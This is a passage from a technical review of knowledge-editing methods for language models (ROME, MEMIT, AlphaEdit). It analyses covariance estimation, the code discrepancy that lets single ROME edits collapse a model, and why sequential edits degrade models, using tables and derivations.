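| Text used for C | Generalisation | Specificity | GSM8K | HumanEval |
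|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia, as in ROME and MEMIT | 44.3 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma collection | 38.3 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| OLMo-Mix | 38.6 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| The model's own output | 38.6 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

Using OLMo-Mix recovered about a third of the arithmetic ability that the edits had destroyed. It also recovered about two fifths of the loss in programming, but that gain is hard to interpret because Dolma's Wikipedia text, which is also encyclopaedic prose, raised HumanEval almost as much. The gain of 9.8 points is only about 16 problems, so part of it may be chance. The arithmetic result is more convincing because Dolma's Wikipedia text hardly improved arithmetic.

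The sample sizes also differed. Kwon and colleagues computed the standard Wikipedia matrix from about 54.8 million tokens, while nearly all the weight in the OLMo-Mix matrix is on 100,000 web tokens, or nine per neuron. If anything, the smaller sample should have put OLMo-Mix at a disadvantage, so the amount of text doesn't explain why it did better.

### Using the model's own output

Few developers publish their pretraining data, and later training on instructions and human preferences changes how a model uses its layers. Kwon and colleagues propose estimating C from text that the model generates. Their method, Moir, picks one token at random from the vocabulary, lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens by ordinary random sampling, and repeats this 100,000 times. It then averages kkᵀ over all the generated tokens (17 million for OLMo-2 and about 25 million for Qwen3-8B). Generating the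 text takes around two hours per model.

The random token prevents the samples from being too alike. When OLMo-2 started from the usual beginning-of-text marker, more than 52 per cent of its outputs opened with the same piece of its chat template, and many then solved a problem or refused a request. With a random first token, no opening word appeared in more than 0.66 per cent of outputs, and the text included code in several languages, prose and mathematics. Kwon and colleagues compared the resulting matrices over 1,000 to 5,000 edits. The average preservation score, which combines six ability tests, was 0.607 with one random token and 0.544 with the usual marker. Four random tokens gave a lower score than one, 0.565, perhaps because a nonsensical opening leads to less natural text.

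Kwon and colleagues also argue that Moir's text resembles post-training data. Their evidence is that the model assigns similar probabilities to documents of both kinds, whereas its probabilities for Wikipedia articles differ more. But two documents can be equally probable and produce quite different keys. Their bound on the error in C depends on the difference between the full distributions of text, which can be much larger than the difference between these probabilities. Comparing the covariance matrices directly would be a better test.

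### What the new covariance gains and costs

The largest improvements came in Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, the model scored 79.9 on GSM8K with Moir's matrix and 10.9 with the Wikipedia matrix, compared with 88.2 before editing. AlphaEdit may be especially sensitive to the sample, because it does not protect directions that matter for arithmetic if they are used too little in Wikipedia text to reach the threshold.

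The next table compares the two matrices in other settings. Efficacy is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.8 on GSM8K.

| Model and edits | Text used for C | Efficacy | Specificity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MEMIT, batch of 2,000 | Wikipedia | 91.6 | 35.9 | 4.0 |
| | Moir | 93.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
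| Qwen3-8B, MEMIT, batch of 5,000 | Wikipedia | 76.7 | 41.2 | 31.9 |
| | Moir | 71.8 | 39.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit, batch of 5,000 | Wikipedia | 80.9 | 63.1 | 12.4 |
| | Moir | 72.8 | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit, batch of 10,000 | Wikipedia | 62.0 | 59.1 | 2.6 |
| | Moir | 47.4 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 |
| | Moir | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 |

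Moir clearly involves a trade-off against editing quality in Qwen3-8B, although Kwon and colleagues say it does not. With 10,000 joint edits, efficacy fell by almost 15 points. With sequential edits, efficacy rose slightly but specificity fell by 20 points, so the model got many more neighbouring facts wrong. The result at 20,000 edits also needs context, because AlphaEdit wrote only 38.8 per cent of the new answers' tokens even with the Wikipedia matrix.

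Some of Moir's advantage might come from writing less new material into the model, which should do less damage, but that can't explain all of it. In Llama-3.1, Moir improved both the edits and the arithmetic score. In Qwen3-8B, Moir's model took in more new material than the Wikipedia model (10,000 edits at 47.4 per cent efficacy, against 5,000 at 80.9 per cent), yet it scored 75.9 on GSM8K and the Wikipedia model scored 12.4.

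A harder objection is that the difference between the two matrices may come from the settings. AlphaEdit's threshold is an absolute number, which Kwon and colleagues chose for each model but apparently did not adjust for each matrix. The same threshold could leave fewer directions open with Moir's matrix than with Wikipedia's. Editing would then protect the model more and write less of each fact, whether or not Moir had found better directions. MEMIT has a similar problem because a C with larger entries acts like a larger λ. Comparing the two matrices over a range of thresholds and penalties would show whether Moir preserves more ability for the same editing success.

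AlphaEdit gained little from Moir in the other two models. After 20,000 joint edits, the GSM8K score in OLMo-2 was 74.5 with Wikipedia and 75.5 with Moir, and in Llama-3.1 it was 71.8 with Wikipedia and 71.6 with Moir. The Wikipedia matrix already preserved arithmetic in both models, but AlphaEdit wrote few of the facts with it, with an efficacy of 24.9 in OLMo-2 and 38.6 in Llama-3.1. Wikipedia was sometimes better for small numbers of edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in OLMo-2, the HumanEval score was 34.1 with Wikipedia and 29.8 with Moir.

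With MEMIT, a better sample delays the damage in these two models but doesn't prevent it. After 5,000 joint edits, Moir's version of OLMo-2 scored 3.0 on GSM8K and its version of Llama-3.1 scored 0.1. Kwon and colleagues say in their main text that Llama keeps a combined preservation score of 0.3 to 0.5 at this point. But that score is a harmonic mean of six components, so it can't exceed 0.006 when one of them is 0.001.

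## Why can a single ROME edit ruin a model?

The models in those experiments lost their ability to do arithmetic after a thousand edits or more, but ROME's original code can do worse damage with one edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli discovered this in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), when they wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts one after another into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. After anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost the facts written earlier, failed at simple language tasks and became hard to edit further. When they wrote the fact that triggered this collapse into a fresh copy of the model, that copy broke down too.

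A single ROME edit that ruins a model is called a *disabling edit*. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. Researchers first took this for a fundamental limitation of ROME, but the cause turned out to be a discrepancy between ROME's formula and its code.

### How often it happens

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, tested an edit for every fact in CounterFact, starting from an unedited model each time. Running benchmarks after each edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average −log P per token of ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 1,000 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues checked that benchmark scores fall as perplexity rises, and counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a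 collapse.

The table shows how many of the 21,919 facts caused one and how the worst edited model performed. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Facts causing collapse | Perplexity, before and after | PIQA, before and after | LAMBADA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 and 179,838 | 70.8 and 52.7 | 44.6 and 0.0 |
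| GPT-J | 85 | 50 and 184,391 | 75.4 and 51.9 | 61.4 and 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 and 7,751 | 78.5 and 50.9 | 68.1 and 0.1 |

Even in GPT-J, only one fact in about 260 caused a collapse, so collapses barely change an average over thousands of edits. The usual specificity tests can also miss a collapse in a single model. After an edit that changed the manufacturer of Apple's Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL passed the test on unrelated facts, although its perplexity was 6,275 and its accuracy on PIQA was little better than chance.

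In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the facts whose edits ruined the model had a single common word as their subject, such as France, Nintendo or Xbox, and the prompt began with that word. In Llama-2-7B, the subjects were mostly names that ended in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

### Two keys in one formula

Two papers found the cause independently: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME's k* is an average over prompts with random prefixes. Let k₀ be the subject's key in the original prompt, with no prefix. The published formula uses k* throughout:

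Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The code instead computes

Δ = (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Multiplying the second Δ by k₀ gives exactly v* − Wk₀, so the edit always produces v* on the original prompt. CounterFact's efficacy score uses that prompt, which helps to explain why the error went unnoticed. At any other key k, the edit adds the residual multiplied by

k*ᵀC⁻¹k/k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀ = α/α₀

where α and α₀ are the propagation scalars of k and k₀ under the published formula. If α₀ is close to 1, the two formulas give nearly the same edit. If α₀ is 0.01, every other key receives a hundred times its proper share.

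With one key, the denominator is q, the squared length of the whitened key, which is positive for any nonzero key. With two different keys, the denominator is the dot product of the whitened keys, which can be negative, or arbitrarily close to zero if the whitened keys are nearly perpendicular.

In the two-neuron example with C = diag(4, 0.25), let k* be (1, 1) and let k₀ be (4, −0.2). C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 4), so the denominator in the code is 0.25 × 4 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the residual r is the same in both formulas, they compare as follows:

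| | Published formula | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 4.25 | 0.2 |
| u | (0.059, 0.941) | (1.25, 20) |
| Change in output at k* | r | 21r |
| Expected disturbance, relative to the squared length of r | 0.235 | 106 |

The code's update is about 21 times too large, and the expected disturbance is about 450 times as high because it grows with the square of the update's size. At ordinary tokens, the root-mean-square change in the output is about 10|r|. If the second entry of k₀ were −0.3 instead, the denominator would be −0.2 and the edit would change the output at k* by the same amount in the opposite direction.

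For any layer, the expected disturbance of the code's edit is

|r|²q/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀)²

This disturbance is 1/cos²θ times the minimum for an edit that writes r at k₀, where θ is the angle between the two keys after whitening.

Yang and colleagues measured the denominators in real models. They also corrected the code to use k* everywhere, a version they call C-ROME, and repeated the edits that had caused collapses.

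| Model | Average denominator, normal facts | Average denominator, collapsing facts | Perplexity, unedited | Highest perplexity, C-ROME on collapsing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 33.2 |

(ROME's code scales C⁻¹k* to length one before using it. The scaling cancels out of the update, but it probably explains why normal denominators are around 10 when q averages 6,400 in GPT-2 XL.)

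The numerators differed much less. In GPT-2 XL they were about twice as large for the collapsing facts, while the updates were roughly 500 times as large as normal, so nearly all of the difference came from the denominator. Correcting the key also prevented the collapses, so the evidence for this cause is strong.

A collapsed model still contains most of the information it learned in training, because the edit changes only one matrix, and changes that matrix's output only along the direction r. *One Mask to Rule Them All* is consistent with this.

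That 2026 paper describes ROME edits that raised perplexity to as much as tens of millions. Pruning the edited model with a learned mask lowered perplexity by several orders of magnitude without changing the edited weights.

### Why the first word is vulnerable

A random prefix moves the subject away from the start of the text, where keys are unlike those at any other position. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that the keys of first tokens were on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. So k₀ comes from a tight cluster that hardly depends on the word, while k* comes from the ordinary keys. When they put random text before the collapsing prompts, the subjects' keys fell among the ordinary ones.

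The pattern also fits the results on zsRE, where no edits caused a collapse. The prompts in zsRE are questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", so they rarely begin with the subject.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested the pattern on three new facts in GPT-2 XL, using the version of ROME in EasyEdit, a widely used editing library. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt, raised perplexity fiftyfold. Edits to Germany in the middle of a prompt and to Sri Lanka at the start did not cause similar damage. "Sri Lanka" has more than one token, and ROME takes the key from the last of them, which isn't at the first position.

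Researchers only partly understand why first tokens have such similar keys. GPT-2 marks each position by adding a learned vector to the token there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first MLP of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, turns the vector for position one into *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Later tokens then direct 56 per cent of their attention to the first position. This share stayed the same when the researchers erased the word at that position, but fell to 2 per cent when they replaced the position's vector with the one for position two.

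If the position also outweighs the word in GPT-2 XL, the model's first-token keys should be similar. Yang and colleagues tried the same substitution in GPT-2 XL, and the average perplexity after the collapsing edits fell from 19,878 to 1,398. The edited models were still badly damaged, and the substitution barely helped in GPT-J, so position vectors can't be the whole explanation.

Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B survive these edits because their tokenisers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. All three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker.

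The 21 facts that still ruin Llama-2-7B may have a related cause. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that the first full stop in a text has massive activations in this model, even when the start marker is present. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the marker doesn't change where they occur in Llama-2-7B. The example prefixes that Gupta and colleagues give all end in a full stop. With such a prefix, the full stop in "Clint Murchison, Jr." is no longer the first, so k* and k₀ could differ sharply. In Mistral-7B, the first full stop has no massive activations when the marker is present, and the same 21 facts do no harm. This explanation is a guess, because Yang and colleagues did not investigate these facts further.

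### What the repair does

Gupta and colleagues tested two repairs. Their r-ROME uses k* everywhere, as C-ROME does, and p-ROME uses k₀ everywhere. The table shows their results for 5,000 separate CounterFact edits.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-J | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-J | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
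| GPT-2 XL | Original code | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | r-ROME | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | p-ROME | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 |

The repair probably helps GPT-J less than it appears to. Meng and colleagues had reported 99.1 for generalisation and 78.9 for the neighbourhood score with the original code, which leaves little for r-ROME to improve. In GPT-2 XL, the repair barely changed the averages, which is expected if the error seriously affects only a few facts. p-ROME generalised less well there, which suggests that averaging over prefixes is useful. r-ROME also prevented sudden collapse over 5,000 sequential edits, though the model still declined gradually.

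The repair keeps the model intact but often fails to write the fact when the subject comes first in the prompt. The edit now produces v* at k*, but a prompt that begins with "China" still produces k₀. At k₀ the edit adds only the fraction α₀ of the residual, which is roughly 0.4 per cent in GPT-2 XL, based on the measured denominators. Yang and colleagues therefore added one of the prefixes from the editing stage to the prompt at test time. The table shows the results for the collapsing facts, as percentages.

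| Model | Efficacy, no prefix | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalisation, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100 | 16.9 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100 | 32.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7 | 91.3 | 29.4 |

The prefix restores efficacy, but generalisation stays well below the 42 to 50 per cent that C-ROME reached on other facts. It is also an awkward remedy, since users have to put irrelevant text before the question.

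p-ROME instead writes the fact at k₀, which has a different drawback. If first-token keys hardly depend on the word, an edit to "China" at the start of a text also changes the output for "Canada", or almost any other word, in that position. The layer receives nearly the same input in each case, so no choice of C can prevent this without a large change to the weights.

### Is the metric at fault?

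The collapse is evidence of a fault in the code. The least disturbing u for writing r at k* is C⁻¹k*/q, and the least disturbing u for writing it at k₀ is C⁻¹k₀/q₀, where q₀ = k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀. The code uses the direction of the solution for k* but scales it to satisfy the constraint at k₀, so the result doesn't minimise the disturbance for either key. In the two-neuron example q₀ is 4.16, and a correct edit at k₀ would have an expected disturbance of only 0.24|r|², compared with the code's 106|r|². Computing uᵀCu before changing the weights would have revealed the problem.

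The metric makes this mistake more dangerous, at least in the example. With the identity in place of C, the same two keys would give a denominator of 3.8 instead of the correct 2, and the update would be about half its proper size. Both keys have a positive component along the busy first neuron, which keeps their ordinary dot product well above zero. C⁻¹ gives that neuron little weight, and the two keys differ on the other one. Neither team ran the faulty code with the identity, so it isn't clear how often real keys behave this way.

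MEMIT uses the same C, but Gupta and colleagues did not find single MEMIT edits that disable a model. When an edit caused a sudden breakdown late in a sequence of MEMIT edits, writing the same fact into an unedited model did not. They suggest that spreading an edit over several layers makes it more stable. MEMIT's penalty probably helps too, because it makes the denominator for a single fact λ + q, which can't fall below λ.

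## Why do models degrade when edits are made one after another?

Repairing ROME's code stops a single edit from ruining a model, but a long series of correct edits can still do so. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes two phases of this decline in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The model first slowly forgets facts from earlier edits and does slightly worse on other tasks, then collapses abruptly.

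Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either jointly or one at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits. The model lost the new facts and became much worse at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Joint editing still worked at 10,000 facts, so the number of facts can't explain the failure.

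Sequential edits degrade some models more than others. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited all 19,086 zsRE facts into models one at a time. With AlphaEdit, efficacy ended at 97.3 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 22.3 in Llama-3-8B. With MEMIT, it ended below 1 in both.

### How the disturbance adds up

Suppose ROME writes n facts into one layer, one after another. Edit i has the key kᵢ, the squared Mahalanobis length qᵢ and the residual rᵢ, which the editor measures on the model as it stands at that moment. The total weight change is

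Δ = Σᵢ rᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ/qᵢ

Substituting this into tr(ΔCΔᵀ) gives the accumulated disturbance as a sum over all pairs of edits:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ·rⱼ)(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ)/(qᵢqⱼ)

The terms with i = j are the disturbances of the separate edits, |rᵢ|²/qᵢ, and the remaining terms come from interactions between edits. If two edits have similar residuals and similar whitened keys, their interaction increases the total disturbance. If the edits are unrelated, the interactions average about zero, so the total disturbance grows in proportion to n.

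To see how much similarity matters, suppose all edits have the same q and equally long residuals. For each pair, multiply the cosine between the residuals by the cosine between the whitened keys, and let s be the average of these products. The accumulated disturbance is then

(|r|²/q)(n + n(n − 1)s)

The second term exceeds the first once n is greater than about 1/s, so even if s is only 0.001, the second term is larger after about 1,000 edits. The edited layers of Llama-3-8B have 14,336 neurons. If every edited key has this average q, 10,000 unrelated edits cause a disturbance of 0.70|r|². If s is 0.001 instead, the same number of edits causes a disturbance of 7.7|r|², which means the output at a typical ordinary token changes by 2.8|r|.

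Real edits probably resemble each other, since every key comes from the end of a name and many facts need the same kind of answer. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) compared the vectors that MEMIT computes for 500 separate edits in Llama-2-7B and found substantial similarities between them. The vectors were less similar when the search used only the MLP's output instead of the whole hidden state, so their method uses the MLP's output to reduce interference between edits.

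Each ROME edit makes the smallest change from the current weights, but a series of edits need not make the smallest total change from the original weights. Suppose two facts have keys with the same q and a cosine of 0.5 after whitening, and both need the same change r from the original outputs. The first edit adds r at the first key and 0.5r at the second. The second edit only needs to add another 0.5r at the second key, but it also adds 0.25r at the first, where the output was already right. The overshoot is larger if the editor ignores the first edit's effect and adds a full r each time.

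| Procedure | Total change at first key | Total change at second key | Accumulated disturbance, in units of one edit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact joint solution | r | r | 1.33 |
| One after the other, with fixed targets | 1.25r | r | 1.75 |
| One after the other, adding r each time | 1.5r | 1.5r | 3 |

If the targets are fixed, the accumulated disturbance can't grow without limit. Let D(A, B) be the root-mean-square difference between the outputs of two weight matrices on ordinary text, and let Ŵ be any matrix that writes all the facts. Each exact edit moves the weights to the nearest matrix that writes the current fact. Ŵ writes that fact too, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

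D(Wᵢ₋₁, Ŵ)² = D(Wᵢ, Ŵ)² + D(Wᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ)²

The distance to Ŵ therefore never increases, so the weights never end up more than twice as far from the original weights as Ŵ is. If Ŵ is the exact joint solution, the accumulated disturbance is at most four times that of the joint solution. The same limit holds if each edit writes only a fraction of its residual, as in MEMIT.

The argument fails if two facts contradict each other at the same key. It is also of little use if two keys nearly coincide, because the joint solution is then itself very disruptive. Most importantly, it assumes that the editor knows every key and every v* in advance. In practice, editors search for each v* in the model they have already edited, so earlier edits can change later targets.

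### What a fixed covariance misses

The editor computes the covariance C before the first edit, from text in which any one subject is rare, so C gives no special protection to facts written by later edits. Each new edit changes the output at an earlier edit's key by αr, where r is the new edit's residual and α is the propagation scalar. If α is typically 0.05 in size, with either sign, and the residuals are unrelated, the error at the earlier key grows with the square root of the number of later edits and is as long as a typical residual after about 400 of them. If all the changes pointed the same way, 20 edits would be enough. This accumulation can account for gradual forgetting even if nothing else goes wrong.

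MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually change several layers (layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3), and edits to the earlier layers shift the keys in the later ones away from those used to compute C. This doesn't happen when an editor changes only one layer. The model computes the keys before it applies W, so editing W leaves the keys for a fixed text unchanged, and C remains exactly right for that text however many edits follow.

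Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts, unrelated to the edits, through a model edited with MEMIT and recorded the representations at the target layer. These had shifted and spread out after 100 edits, and much more so after 500. The experiment doesn't show how much C itself changes.

Successive edits can build up large weight changes along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, while the expected disturbance stays small. The expected disturbance multiplies each squared weight change by the eigenvalue of C along its direction, so if the eigenvalue is 0.0001, a weight change of 10|r| adds only 0.01|r|². C⁻¹ weights each edit towards such directions. The accumulated changes start to matter when a key has a large component along the same direction. That key might belong to another subject, come from a type of text missing from the sample, or have drifted because of edits to earlier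 layers.

The weights do grow. Li and Chu recorded the norm of the edited matrix in Llama-2-7B, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 116.6 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 116.9 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 121.7 |
| 500 | – | 6,307 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291 |

MEMIT's norm rose by only 4 per cent over the first 100 edits, then became 52 times as large over the next 400.

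Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, compared editing with fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL. By the end of a sequence of zsRE edits, the sum of the absolute weights had risen by 317 per cent with ROME and 61 per cent with MEMIT. Fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 per cent. They take the larger increases from editing as a sign that it adds noise to the weights. But weights can change a great deal while the sum of their absolute values stays the same, so the small figure for fine-tuning doesn't show that it changed the weights little.

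### When the targets grow with the weights

The abrupt phase needs something that accelerates. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* proposes a feedback loop between the weights and v*, and derives it for the Euclidean edit, which uses the identity in place of C. Expanding the squared norm after one such edit gives

|Wₙ|² = |Wₙ₋₁|² + (|v*|² − |Wₙ₋₁k*|²)/|k*|²

The weights' norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both values rise roughly linearly with the squared norm of the weights, and that the new value's squared length rises faster. Apart from a constant, each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by a number slightly above 1, so the norm grows exponentially. When they tested this by fitting the logarithm of the norm during sequential MEMIT edits in Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm rose almost in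 a straight line.

The identity has a counterpart for ROME. With covariance weighting, the same algebra applies to tr(WCWᵀ), which is the mean squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text:

tr(WₙCWₙᵀ) = tr(Wₙ₋₁CWₙ₋₁ᵀ) + (|v*|² − |Wₙ₋₁k*|²)/q

Suppose each edit replaces an output of typical length with a v* 3.2 times as long. If q is 14,336, the mean squared output then doubles about every 1,100 edits, and after 10,000 edits the layer's outputs are about 25 times their original length. If v* instead stayed the same length from edit to edit, growth would slow as the outputs being replaced approached that length.

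Limiting the size of each step doesn't necessarily stop this loop. MEMIT caps the change in the hidden state in proportion to that state's length, so the cap rises as the state grows.

The exponential law is only approximate. In Li and Chu's measurements, the norm grew 52-fold between edits 100 and 500 but only by half over the next 500. Liu and colleagues also observed strong oscillations, especially in GPT-J, where the norm sometimes fell sharply from one edit to the next.

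Longer outputs can also damage the model more directly. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) points out that if the edited layers produce longer vectors, those layers outweigh others in the hidden state. This helps the new facts override the old ones, but it also masks information that other tasks need. After 10,000 facts were edited in batches of 100, the norm of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

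### Adding the past keys

To protect earlier edits, an editor can add their keys to the covariance term. MEMIT's matrix for edit j then becomes

Aⱼ = λC + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, summed over edits 1 to j

and the update is

Δⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁ + rⱼkⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹

where Δⱼ is the total change after j edits. Liu and colleagues call this *history-regularised* editing. AlphaEdit uses it too, with its projection in place of C. A *history-agnostic* editor, such as ordinary MEMIT, includes only the current key.

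Suppose an earlier key and a new one have the same q and a cosine of ρ after whitening. Without history, the earlier key receives a fraction ρ of the change that the edit makes at the new key. With the earlier key in the matrix, the fraction falls to

ρ/(1 + (1 − ρ²)q/λ)

If λ = q and ρ = 0.5, the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The protection is weaker for very similar keys. At ρ = 0.99, the fraction falls only to 0.97.

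The Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from successive noisy measurements, uses this kind of update. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a Kalman filter as a memory layer in a sequence model. The filter's covariance matrix corresponds to Aⱼ⁻¹. Each stored key reduces the uncertainty along its direction, so later writes change the memory less in that direction. In one example, two keys of length one had a cosine of about 0.77. After repeated writes at the first key, a write at the second changed the first key's output only 0.25 times as much as the second's. If the covariance were reset before each write, as in a history-agnostic editor, this ratio would stay at 0.77.

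Adding past keys still doesn't make sequential editing equivalent to batch editing. The joint solution is Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, where Bⱼ is the sum of rᵢkᵢᵀ over the first j edits and each rᵢ comes from the original model. One more edit adds rⱼkⱼᵀ to B and kⱼkⱼᵀ to A, so

ΔⱼAⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁(Aⱼ − kⱼkⱼᵀ) + rⱼkⱼᵀ

Multiplying by Aⱼ⁻¹ gives the *batch-equivalent* update:

Δⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁ + (rⱼ − Δⱼ₋₁kⱼ)kⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹

The additional term subtracts the change that earlier edits already made at the new key. Without it, the editor can add the same change twice, as in the last row of the example with two facts. An editor that measures its residual on the current model makes this subtraction automatically. The batch-equivalent method then differs mainly because it computes v* in the original model, so the targets can't drift.

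### Three bounds on growth

Liu and colleagues derived upper bounds on how much the norm of W can grow after t edits. They assume that no residual is longer than c_r, that no key is longer than c_k, and that the keys have a mean squared component of at least a along every direction. With l as the smallest eigenvalue of the preserved keys' matrix, the bounds are:

| Method | Upper bound on growth | Dependence on t |
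|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | c_r t/(2√l) | linear |
| History-regularised | (c_r c_k/a)(1 + log t) | logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | c_r c_k/a | none |

A history-agnostic editor uses the same preservation matrix at every step, so each edit can add as much to the weight change as the one before. If the matrix also includes earlier edits, it grows in proportion to the number of edits, t, and edit t can add at most a multiple of 1/t. The bound on the total change then grows like log t. The batch-equivalent editor divides the sum of all t residuals by a matrix that also grows in proportion to t, so the total change stays bounded.

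The last two bounds assume that the edited keys alone cover every input direction, which takes at least as many edits as the layer has neurons. The experiments in Llama-3-8B don't meet this assumption, because they stopped at 10,000 edits and each layer has 14,336 neurons. The bounds could apply to GPT-2 XL, which has only 6,400 neurons per layer.

The linear bound can be consistent with exponential growth because it depends on the assumption about the residuals. If residuals lengthen as the weights grow, c_r is no longer constant and the total can grow faster than linearly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for models close to collapse. The bounds therefore show how fast errors can accumulate while the residuals stay limited in size, but they don't explain why the residuals grow.

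The measurements follow the predicted order. History-agnostic editors failed within a few hundred edits, while history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. For history-regularised MEMIT, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and sentiment classification deteriorated. Liu and colleagues also measured |ΔK₀|, where the columns of K₀ are the preserved keys. Up to a constant factor, |ΔK₀| is the square root of the accumulated disturbance, which these editors are designed to minimise. It stayed lowest for batch-equivalent MEMIT.

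The next table shows how batch-equivalent MEMIT affected Qwen3-8B as the number of CounterFact edits grew. Scores on the language tests are accuracies, and the last two rows give the norms of two edited matrices.

| | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing success | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| SST, sentiment | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
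| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 193 | 212 |
| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 202 | 214 |

The norm was still rising at 10,000 edits. A constant upper bound allows this, since it says only that the growth must eventually stop.

#### Running it in practice

The equivalence with the batch solution holds in exact arithmetic, but the fastest version of the method updates Aⱼ⁻¹ directly after each edit, so rounding errors accumulate. In Qwen3-8B, this version reached a success rate of 81.2 per cent after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 91.3 per cent for the batch solution. Recomputing the inverse after each edit raised the rate to 88.2 per cent, and recomputing the whole weight change from A and B raised it to the batch result. The fastest version does save time, taking about 9 hours for 10,000 edits in Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT.

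The equivalence also requires the edited layers to have independent objectives. Standard MEMIT doesn't meet this requirement, so the sums stored in A and B for later layers become outdated. Liu and colleagues tested the method under these conditions in Qwen3-8B, again with 10,000 edits.

| Method | CounterFact success | CounterFact locality | zsRE success | zsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch MEMIT | 92.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
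| Sequential, v* from the original model | 89.7 | 9.0 | 88.8 | 37.4 |
| Sequential, v* from the edited model | 93.8 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 37.8 |

Using v* from the original model lowered performance by only two or three points, so outdated statistics were not a serious problem here. The drop might have been larger if the weights had drifted further.

### Limits on the values and the weights

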